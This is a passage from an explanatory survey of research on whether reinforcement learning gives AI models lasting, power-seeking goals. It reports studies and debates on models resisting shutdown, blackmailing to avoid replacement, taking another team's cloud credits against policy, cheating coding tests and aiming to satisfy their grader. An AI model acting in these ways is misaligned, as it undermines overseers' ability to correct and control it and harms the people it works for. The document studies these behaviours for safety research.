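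Another commenter asked whether harmlessness is itself a lasting goal about the world, since a truly harmless model always cares whether its actions hurt anyone. The author replied that harmlessness could instead limit which plans the model considers. The commenter thought that reliably avoiding harmful plans still amounted to caring about consequences. Even if the commenter is right, avoiding causing harm doesn't give a model an open-ended reason to seek power, as trying to minimize harm in the world would.

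The author conceded that very long training episodes would increase the danger. Even a goal that ends with such an episode can be ambitious.

### What a count of goals can prove

The counting argument concludes that training will probably give a model a bad goal, because many goals would lead it to behave well in training and developers want only a few of them. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this inference, which they identify as one of Carlsmith's central reasons for expecting schemers.

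They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't learn anything useful. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to inputs made up of ten yes-or-no facts, and it trains on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. More than 16 million rules (2²⁴) fit all the training examples but differ on the remaining 24 inputs, and only one gets all 24 right. A rule picked at random from these would get about half of the 24 right. Yet real networks often do far better than chance on examples they haven't seen, because training favours some rules over others.

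The same applies to goals. The chance of a harmful goal depends on which goals training favours as well as on how many fit the training. Suppose one helpful goal and 1,000 harmful ones fit equally well. If training were equally likely to find each of them, the chance of a harmful goal would be 99.9%. If it were 10,000 times as likely to find the helpful goal as any particular harmful one, the chance would be about 9%.

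Pope had made the point with a parody, which *Two Tales of AI Takeover* retells. An image generator could secretly draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw what the user asked for. There are countless llamas it could draw this way, but nobody concludes that image generators do this.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith had relied more on what he called a hazy count than on a strict one. He thought so many goals would motivate scheming that the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. The hazy count is more defensible because it doesn't treat all goals as equally likely. But it puts the burden of proof on the optimists, and the llama example shows why they needn't accept that burden until someone gives a reason to expect hidden long-term goals at all.

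Defenders of the counting argument replied that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years learning how to stop them from memorising their training data. Nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Memorisation is also easier to detect, because a network that has memorised its examples fails on new ones, and its developers can see this before they release it. A schemer would pass the new tests too, so developers could improve their methods in the same way only if they could tell its good behaviour from that of a model that wasn't scheming.

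Belrose and Pope are right that we can infer very little about which goals training will produce from the number of possible goals alone. That doesn't show that good goals are likely, since training in CoinRun tended to produce the wrong one until the researchers changed the levels. Critics have made similar complaints about later versions of the argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that they support their prediction of alien preferences with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence about AI.

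## The dispute over reasoning models, 2024–2025

Until 2024, language models had received only small amounts of the kind of training the argument was about. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, and reported that reinforcement learning had been a key part of its training. OpenAI didn't publish the details, so outsiders could only guess whether it had rewarded o1 for right answers, good steps or both.

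In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and an account of its training. An experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained almost purely on outcomes, which made it the closest thing yet to a real example of what the argument describes.

### Rewarding only the answer

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a base model, which had only learned to predict text, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions first, but Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, each with reasoning and a final result. A program gave one reward for a correct result, which it checked against the known answer or by running tests on the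 code, and another for setting out the reasoning and result in the required format. No person or network judged the reasoning itself.

The algorithm then compared the answers to the same question with one another. Answer *i* got a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Apart from dividing by std(r), this is the same calculation as in the dates example, so training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

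Suppose the model writes eight answers, all in the right format, and two of them are correct. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Because of the division, the scores depend on how hard the model found the question:

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
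|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The algorithm gives a correct answer the most weight when the model almost always gets the question wrong, and it strengthens everything in that answer, including the reasoning. So the model can learn an approach that worked once and that nobody demonstrated. The algorithm would strengthen a rare way of fooling the checking program just as much.

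During training, R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Its answers also got longer. It began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started to use the word "wait" much more often. A reward for results alone brought out these general ways of solving problems, which supports part of the planning step. The support is only partial because checking algebra is very different from choosing actions by their effects on the world.

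Guo and colleagues also explain why they gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps, the approach Ought had favoured. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to tell whether one is correct, since models may judge badly and people can't judge enough of them. A model under training also learns to exploit a network that judges its steps, so developers have to keep retraining that network. Networks that judge results can be exploited too, and R1-Zero's training didn't use those either. The finished R1 did need them for tasks like conversation, where no program can check the answer, but DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 training steps of RL because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

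Guo and colleagues expected RL to surpass people at tasks that a program can reliably check. This gave developers a strong reason to find automatic checks for more kinds of work.

### Why some researchers saw a turn for the worse

Abram Demski, who had worked at MIRI, objected to o1 in *o1 is a bad idea* (November 2024). He praised GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for basically doing what it looks like it is doing. For example, when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, it doesn't count the death of every living thing as a success. Researchers at MIRI had tried to express ideas like human values mathematically and found it very hard, while language models had learned usable versions from text. But these versions are rough, and Demski didn't expect them to survive strong optimisation. He thought o1's heavier use of RL brought back the old problem of having to specify a goal exactly right.

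He also thought people would find o1's reasoning harder to trust than GPT-4's. Nobody trained GPT-4 to write whatever words would improve its final answer, so its written steps are, in a weak sense, how it reached that answer. o1's training reinforces any text that leads to better answers. That text might be better reasoning, but it might also be odd phrases that happen to prompt the model well. In principle, the model could develop a private language.

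R1-Zero soon provided some evidence for this worry, since it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly, but DeepSeek accepted this in the finished R1 for the sake of readability. Readable reasoning helps people notice a model's bad goals, although it doesn't give the model good ones. One commenter on Demski's post expected companies to be less careful later, moving from readable chains of thought to unreadable ones and then to models that reason without words, because each stage would be more capable, though less safe, than the last.

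Nadav Brandes connected the new training to planning more directly in the December 2024 post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. He argued that a model trained to imitate people is under little pressure to exceed human ability and has no reason to lie strategically, because nobody trained it to plan ahead. He thought RL on hard problems rewards planning, and so encourages strategic and agent-like behaviour. He did not object to elaborate systems built from many calls to a language model, provided the model itself had learned from text and a little human feedback.

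A commenter asked why RL from human feedback wouldn't have the same effect. Brandes replied that planning ahead helps a model solve complicated problems but is less useful for writing a passage that somebody will like. That seems right for a short reply to a user, but in Cotra's scenario people rate long, difficult projects, where planning would help a great deal. The length and difficulty of the task probably matter more than whether a person or a program gives the reward.

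The same commenter argued that if two systems are equally capable, the one that does more of its thinking in readable text is safer than the one that does it all inside the network. On this view, o1 was an improvement on building a larger GPT-4. Brandes answered that the comparison treated the level of capability as given, when the first priority should be staying below a dangerous level.

MIRI made the broadest claim. *The Problem*, published on MIRI's website in February 2025, describes solving problems over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Soares had written something similar about wanting, but MIRI could now point to o1. *The Problem* reports that o1 did more long-term planning than earlier language models and acted more tenaciously, as MIRI's view predicts.

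MIRI's main example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans as soon as the opponent blocks them. MIRI then repeats Soares's points that an AI pursuing a real-world goal in this way would treat people who tried to stop it as obstacles, and that training, like natural selection, tends to instil the wrong goals.

Critics have suggested animal breeding as a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders, like developers, can deliberately select for friendliness. This makes a good outcome look more achievable. But breeders can select only for behaviour they can observe, and a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently than it would elsewhere.

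The evidence from o1's tenacity is also limited, because a model can persist through every obstacle in a task and have no further aim once it finishes, like the coding agent with the stubborn bug. *Instrumental Convergence*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that would want the whole universe because it has open-ended preferences that no amount of resources can fully satisfy. The dispute over o1 and R1 is about whether rewarding right answers would produce such preferences.

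### Chess programs, short problems and human text

In the arguments that followed o1's release, some people took chess programs as evidence that rewarding results isn't dangerous in itself. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess purely from the results of games against itself and became far better than any person, but it has never shown any sign of seeking power outside the game. Chess rewards a kind of power-seeking, since a player with more pieces and more room to move usually wins, but what AlphaZero learned applies only to the board.

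Others answered that a language model knows about money, computers and the people who run them, so if training made it good at getting results, it could use that skill in the real world. AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, lacks this strategic awareness. It is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that outcome-based training always produces ambitious goals, but weak evidence about what such training does to a language model.

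The training tasks are a better reason not to worry about the first reasoning models. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, pointed out to Brandes that OpenAI was using RL to get correct answers to questions, not to accomplish things in the world, so his concerns were "not fully in play". A maths problem ends when the model answers. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and it had no chance to gain money or influence while solving a maths problem. Training on such problems gives a model no practice in acquiring power and no direct reward for caring about what happens next year.

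Brandes agreed that RL on real-world tasks was far more dangerous than RL on mathematics, but he expected real-world training to become common soon. Herd also expected people to turn these models into agents. Both forecasts have held up well, so the fact that R1 was trained on short, closed problems is much less reassuring about later models.

Longer tasks make training slower. Guo and colleagues used little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. R1-Zero trained for about 650 rounds, and in each one it wrote thousands of answers and then learned from them. If every attempt had lasted a month, 650 rounds would have taken 54 years, even if all the attempts in each round ran at the same time. Developers can use fewer rounds, speed up tasks with simulations or reward progress along the way. They can also train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over.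 But training directly on a year of business results, which is the most worrying case, is also among the slowest and most expensive. One participant in the debate thought that AI trained on year-long tasks with no reward until the end would lose out to AI trained with quicker feedback.

Another reply is that RL mostly strengthens habits the model learned from human writing, and that people who do algebra aren't usually seeking power over the world. DeepSeek's team had first tried their method on smaller base models, which didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME problems. They concluded that a large pretrained model already has considerable potential for reasoning, which RL brings out. The large model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions that RL could reinforce. A commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* added that ambitious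 tasks provide less training data, so there might never be enough to push a model far from human patterns of thought.

This is a good reason to expect early reasoning models to think in recognisably human ways, but it gets weaker as developers do more RL. DeepSeek's algorithm included a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but the team replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so small changes could add up to a large one. Human writing is also full of ambitious people, and RL on ambitious tasks could strengthen the habits a model learned from them.

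### Amodei's doubts and the critics' answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the argument at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He states the argument in a form that fits modern RL well. In this version, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many environments, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, and the model generalises that lesson. It may develop an inherent tendency to seek power, or learn to reason about each task in a way that leads it to seek power as a means. It then seeks power in the real world too, which it treats as just another task.

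Unlike Omohundro's, this version of the argument doesn't depend on the model starting with an ambitious goal, because the training itself rewards power-seeking. Ngo and colleagues had suggested something similar about a model that learns to want resources for their own sake. But the argument holds only if gaining power earns more reward in the training environments. A model has little power to gain when proving a theorem in a closed program, but plenty when running a simulated company for a year.

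Amodei objects that people have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, nobody can reliably predict from first principles how a model will generalise from millions of training environments. He also thinks the argument assumes that a model derives everything it does from one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complicated than that. According to Amodei, models inherit a huge range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from pretraining, and later training is thought to select among these more than it creates a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model needn't work out its methods from the goal alone.

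He still considers misalignment a real risk, but neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles. Models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and he expects some of it to be both persistent and destructive, especially as models become coherent enough for longer tasks. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, decide that humans deserve extinction because they eat animals, or simply have a power-hungry personality. He therefore keeps the misfit step but drops the claim that training on outcomes pushes models towards ambition in particular.

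In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira and his guest Harlan Stewart, who works for MIRI, accuse Amodei of a straw man for saying that his opponents consider disaster inevitable. They have a point, because MIRI describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments don't intervene, not as a certainty. Its research leadership puts the chance above 90%. But Amodei also denies that disaster is probable, so they would still disagree if he corrected the word.

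Yudkowsky objected to describing such a system as "monomaniacally" focused. A system with a hundred open-ended wants would have as much use for resources as one that wanted only paperclips, so finding many motives in a model isn't reassuring in itself. But some motives limit how a system pursues the others, just as the other things Thorstad cares about keep him from robbing a bank. The risk depends on whether a model has such limits and whether they hold when the stakes are high.

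One critic on LessWrong argued that Amodei had overlooked how generally useful power is, in markets, biology and computer security, whatever anyone discovers about Claude's personality. The critic said that an AI that didn't seek power in any form wouldn't be powerful enough to do what people want from it, and that if somebody did build a restrained system that was powerful enough, someone else could build a stronger one without the restraint. This last point is about competition, and could be true even if ordinary training never produced an ambitious goal.

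A defender of Amodei replied that a system can have an incentive without acting on it. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to write a program. An agent that reasons purely about consequences looks for whatever would make the program most likely to exist, and it may notice that controlling the world would help. An agent whose training has shaped it to write good code can follow that argument and still start writing code. Likewise, people often feel no urge to do something drastic even when they can find no flaw in the argument for it.

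People also reason about consequences when they have to, as they did to reach the Moon. But experts in established fields often just see what to do, and working everything out from the goal is more typical of beginners. The defender thought language models so far acted mostly from trained dispositions, and saw no strong argument that developers couldn't keep them that way. The critic thought such details about current models didn't matter, because competition rewards whatever gets results.

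Reasoning models fit neither description neatly. R1-Zero's habit of stopping to check its work is a trained disposition, but it uses that habit to search for whatever gets the right answer. An agent could likewise plan skilfully within a task while its training keeps it from even considering theft or sabotage. Such a disposition is most likely to hold in familiar work like coding, where the agent has practised doing the job properly many times. In a job that nobody has practised, like Carlsmith's example of building a car on a new planet, the agent would have to work out its methods from the goal, and there is less reason to be confident that the disposition would still rule out gaining power.

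## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning makes models more power-seeking

Amodei complained that nobody can reliably predict from first principles what a model will learn from its training environments. The alternative is to train models and observe what they learn. An ideal experiment would measure how often a model seeks power, train it with RL on outcomes, and then measure again in situations unlike the training tasks. Most experiments so far do only part of this.

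### Power in text games

The first large test was MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text adventure games in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels on the scenes record acts such as deception, theft and killing, as well as four kinds of power: money, physical energy, social influence and effects on other characters' well-being. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning agents without ethical guardrails achieved the most in these games and also behaved unethically most often.

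In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison on ten of the games. They trained a separate agent for each game and scored its power and ethical violations on a scale where a player choosing at random scores 100.

| Player | Points, as % of the maximum | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| RL for game reward alone | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
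| RL with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model with no training on the games | 12.8 | 101 | 104 |

Training for reward clearly produced agents that gained more power. But a penalty based on a second network's predictions of which actions were immoral, harmful or power-seeking removed nearly all of the extra power and lowered reward by only two points. The agents could therefore earn most of the reward without the extra power. They had learned to seek power because nothing in the reward discouraged it, rather than because they could hardly win otherwise.

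The power score is also a total over every scene a player visits, so a player who lasts longer can score higher even if its individual choices are no more power-seeking. Each agent learned a single game and was tested on that same game, so, like AlphaZero, it had no chance to carry a tendency to seek power into other settings.

### Comparing finished models

Yufei He and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models more power-seeking in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people, and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. In one scenario, the model manages a team of three, one of whom falls ill on the first day. The model has to write a progress report for a boss who cares only about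 results and may replace the model. Another language model judges whether the answer shows instrumental convergence. The test therefore measures what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do.

Yufei He and colleagues compared models trained by direct RL, such as o1, with models trained on human preferences, such as GPT-4o. The reasoning models had consistently higher rates of pursuing instrumental goals. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer and Instrumental Goals* (2025), a reading group that discussed the paper took this result seriously but found the comparison weak. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, but outsiders can't confirm that the two differ only in their RL training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no counterpart. The group thought the only sound pairing was DeepSeek-V3 with R1, because DeepSeek had said publicly that it built R1 on V3. It also thought that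 some scenarios nudged models towards the behaviour being tested for.

Ordinary chat models often give answers that show instrumental convergence. In *InstrumentalEval*, a later version of the test in the public collection Inspect Evals, GPT-4o did so in 53.9% of all scenarios and 95% of those about shutdown, but in none of those about deception. The categories are small, so a few answers can change a score considerably. In the category on appearing aligned, which has 11 scenarios, GPT-4o scored 36.4% in this version and 63.6% with the original code, a difference of three answers.

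The wording of the instructions can matter far more than the kind of training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested several versions of Qwen3, an open model, with a short instruction added to each scenario. One instruction told the model to put finishing its objective first and to preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be open and to obey human overrides. In the larger chat version, the rate of instrumental-convergence behavior was 81.7% with the first instruction and 2.8% with the second. In the reasoning version of the same size, the rates were 73.2% and 4.2%.

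Reasoning training was associated with a slightly lower rate under one instruction and a slightly higher rate under the other, but Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. Every run included one of the two instructions, so the results don't show either model's rate without them. They mostly show that these models follow instructions, which is reassuring only if the person giving the instructions has good intentions.

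### One model through its training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided the main weakness of He's comparison by following a single model. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at successive points in training). Its training had three stages, in order: imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning), learning from pairs of answers to favour the better one (preference training), and RLVR. Alparslan and colleagues gave the 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints. GPT-4o scored each answer between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental convergence.

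| Checkpoint | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RL step 100 | 36.8% | 26.3–48.7% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RL step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RL step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| RL step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RL step 1375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

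In a larger model of the same family, with 32 billion weights instead of 7 billion, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training. Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two checkpoints, so nobody knows whether the larger model's rate also rose in between.

The intervals are wide because a single scenario changes the rate by 1.3 points. The smaller model's first and last checkpoints have overlapping intervals, but both answered the same scenarios, so comparing their answers scenario by scenario is more sensitive. Between the first and last checkpoints, 13 scenarios changed from showing instrumental convergence to not showing it, and only three changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

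Alparslan and colleagues ran two tests of their own on the full scores, and both support the conclusion that the fall was real. Their p-values, which give the chance of a fall at least this large if training made no difference, are 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the main text. The mismatch is a reporting error, but the conclusion holds because all four values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

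The evidence for the early rise is much weaker than the evidence for the later fall. Most of the rise came during preference training, before RLVR began. Over the next 600 steps, the rate stayed between about 32% and 41%, except for the peak at step 200.

The judging was also least reliable at that peak, step 200. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average but on only 55% at step 200, where GPT-4o had marked 46% of answers as instrumental convergence. That is barely better than chance, since a second judge marking answers at random would agree with GPT-4o on 46% to 54% of them, depending on how many it marked. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers, though agreement is easier when very few answers qualify.

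Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether threatening language in some prompts could explain the pattern. Differences in how scenarios were framed accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, and the fall was unchanged when they removed the simplest form of this influence.

A more worrying possibility is that the test's 1,024-token limit on answers lowered the measured rate without making the model any less inclined to seek power. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during RL, and if OLMo's did too, a late checkpoint might have reached the limit before proposing anything.

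Despite these doubts, the result counts against the simplest form of the prediction, that more RL on outcomes makes models more power-seeking. If RL had such an effect on OLMo-3, it was too small or too brief to show at the end of training.

### What maths and code leave out

Alparslan and colleagues suggest an explanation. A program that checks maths answers gives a model little reason to gather resources, protect itself or deceive anyone. RL may have concentrated the model on the reasoning that the checker rewards, making everything else rarer, including talk of avoiding shutdown. They add that the underlying tendency could remain even if the talk became rarer. A model that writes less about appearing aligned might be reasoning about it less, or might only be writing that reasoning down less often.

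MACHIAVELLI and OLMo-3 both fit Amodei's version of the argument, in which models learn to seek power because it earns reward in training. The game agents gained more power after training in which it raised their reward, while OLMo-3 ended up proposing less power-seeking after training in which power was useless. But the argument also requires that a model trained where power is rewarded will go on to seek it elsewhere, which neither experiment tested. To test this, researchers would have to train a language model on long tasks in which money and influence raise the reward, and then watch what it does in unrelated work.

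*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* comes closer in one respect, because the training rewarded bad behaviour. To test Cotra's prediction that intense RL makes models both strongly goal-directed and misaligned, the researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned. This is some evidence against the idea that any bad habit learned in RL will lead to much worse behaviour. But a model gains no money or influence by cheating on a coding test, so the experiment is a better test of misfit than of power-seeking.

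### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Another group of experiments tests for self-protection, the drive that Omohundro thought easiest to explain. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, across more than 100,000 trials, several leading models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down before they had finished a task.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that much of models' apparent self-preservation comes from unclear instructions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem without looking around first, even briefly. It complied in 7% of runs, but in 84% when they warned it beforehand that it might have to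 allow a shutdown.

Then they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over all its other instructions. It complied in all 1,000 runs, and again when they said it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With these clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time too. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

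Resistance to shutdown depended on whether the order to allow it conflicted with an unfinished task. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when threatened with being wiped, but this did not happen. Gemini's written reasoning also supports the task-conflict explanation. In 89% of the runs where it had been warned and still failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

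Palisade Research, which ran the original tests, also tried clearer instructions and found that they reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that models may have a mild preference for staying on, but argue that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one. They also think the test reveals a real risk of accidents, since people who instruct an agent can't foresee every conflict between their instructions.

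One commenter replied that unclear instructions didn't fully explain the behaviour. In the commenter's view, the model had inferred that being shut down would stop it from finishing, which is the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, and it gave higher priority to following instructions once they were clear. The commenter expected RL on long tasks to strengthen such reasoning, and doubted that developers could list every unwanted shortcut in a prompt.

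Much of the exchange then concerned the distinction between narrow and general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, RL has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The commenter thought the distinction mattered little, because an AI that worked out in every session that power was useful would be about as dangerous as one that always wanted it. The reply was that if people can set an AI's goal in each session, they can also set limits that override that goal.

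That answer is convincing for current models, which obeyed a one-line limit thousands of times. It is less convincing for a model that runs a company for a year under a rule against doing anything its creators would disapprove of, because the model would have to interpret much of what the rule covers. Only the general kind would be evidence that training had produced a lasting goal, and these shutdown tests provide hardly any such evidence.

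### Reading too much into behaviour

Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic experiment that is harder to explain by unclear instructions. Models played an assistant at a fictional company that planned to replace them, and most resorted to blackmail even when nobody had given them a goal to protect. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object to experiments of this kind. They point out that the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to avoid replacement and put it under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

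Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe caused excitement when she signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. The enthusiasts had relied on striking anecdotes, without clearly defining what would count as language or setting out what else might explain the signs.

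They find the same faults in many AI studies. For example, one team counted an unexpected chess move as a possible attempt to hack the game, though the model might have played badly. In shutdown tests, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions and treat its wavering as a sign of self-preservation. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver in the same way, and people would not see that as a threat to humanity.

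The dessert example is a good reason not to infer a survival drive from wavering. The wavering is still worrying, because an agent that can't decide whether to let itself be switched off may do harm whatever its motive. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. They ask for control conditions, measured frequencies and a clear statement of the theory being tested.

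### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, meet many of these demands. They test ten models on seven office-style computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of credits for its cloud services. The agent can scale the services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval from finance. In others, the shortcut is to tamper with controls that are about to shut down a machine or a training run. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, and a program checks what the agent did.

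Each task came in eight versions that changed the circumstances, and each model tried every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Six of the versions show what made the difference:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 |
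| Shortcut allowed | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

Comparing the two versions that allowed the shortcut provides the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Models almost never took the shortcut when it didn't help. So they took it because it helped them complete the task, which is instrumental reasoning in the narrow sense, and not by accident or to act out a story about rogue AI. These two versions account for 18 of the 86 cases, and in those 18 the models broke no rule.

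Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate at which models took the shortcut from about 2% to 18%, while telling them that success was critical made no difference. In most cases, the model tried the approved procedure first and took the shortcut only after that failed. When the procedure for getting cloud credits was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

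A follow-up tested simple remedies on two Gemini models, using the blocked versions of three tasks. Without a remedy, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, but their tasks were short and offered little opportunity for it. An agent that took credits to keep a service running had nothing else to use them for, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a model whose only goal was to finish the task from one that would have kept the credits for a later purpose.

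The experiment also didn't include versions of the models from before RL, so it can't show whether RL made them more or less likely to take the shortcut. It did find large differences between models. The two Gemini models took the shortcut in about 17% of runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. All four models come from companies that use RL heavily, so other choices in how developers train their models can apparently outweigh any effect of RL, at least on tasks this short.

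## Whether trained models aim at reward or at something longer-term

An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task might be aiming to complete the task, to get a high score, or to reach some further goal that a high score would help with. Short tests like those in *Instrumental Choices* can't distinguish these aims. The argument depends on goals that outlast the task, so it matters which kind of aim training tends to produce. In 2026 researchers found a way to test whether models aim at the score.

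### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The test came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it keeps track of its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one clear example, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 when a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

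Examples like this don't show how common the tendency is. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend. Telling a model in the prompt that its grader has unusual tastes doesn't work well as a way to distinguish the two, because a capable model may suspect a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this on GPT-5.5, the model suspected a test and wrote its code the way the user would prefer.

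Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs by further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as company memos and news articles, set in a world where an OpenAI grader rewards a certain style of code. They then trained the models under study on these documents as if they were ordinary text. The documents described what the grader rewards but did not mention AI models that follow the style, since the trained models might simply have imitated them.

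A single belief would still be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes single quotation marks, and starts to use them, may have concluded that users like them too. So the documents described a conflict, for instance between a grader that wants single quotation marks and an OpenAI leadership that wants double ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

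gap = rate(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − rate(grader wants double, leadership wants single)

Here the rate is the share of programs in which the copy uses single quotation marks. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model influenced by neither party would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

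To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap pointed to the right party every time. On three other coding tests, it did so for two of the versions, but for the one trained to please users it pointed slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned to favour its intended party less well than the other two had, so the training may be at fault rather than the measure.

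### What changed during o3's training

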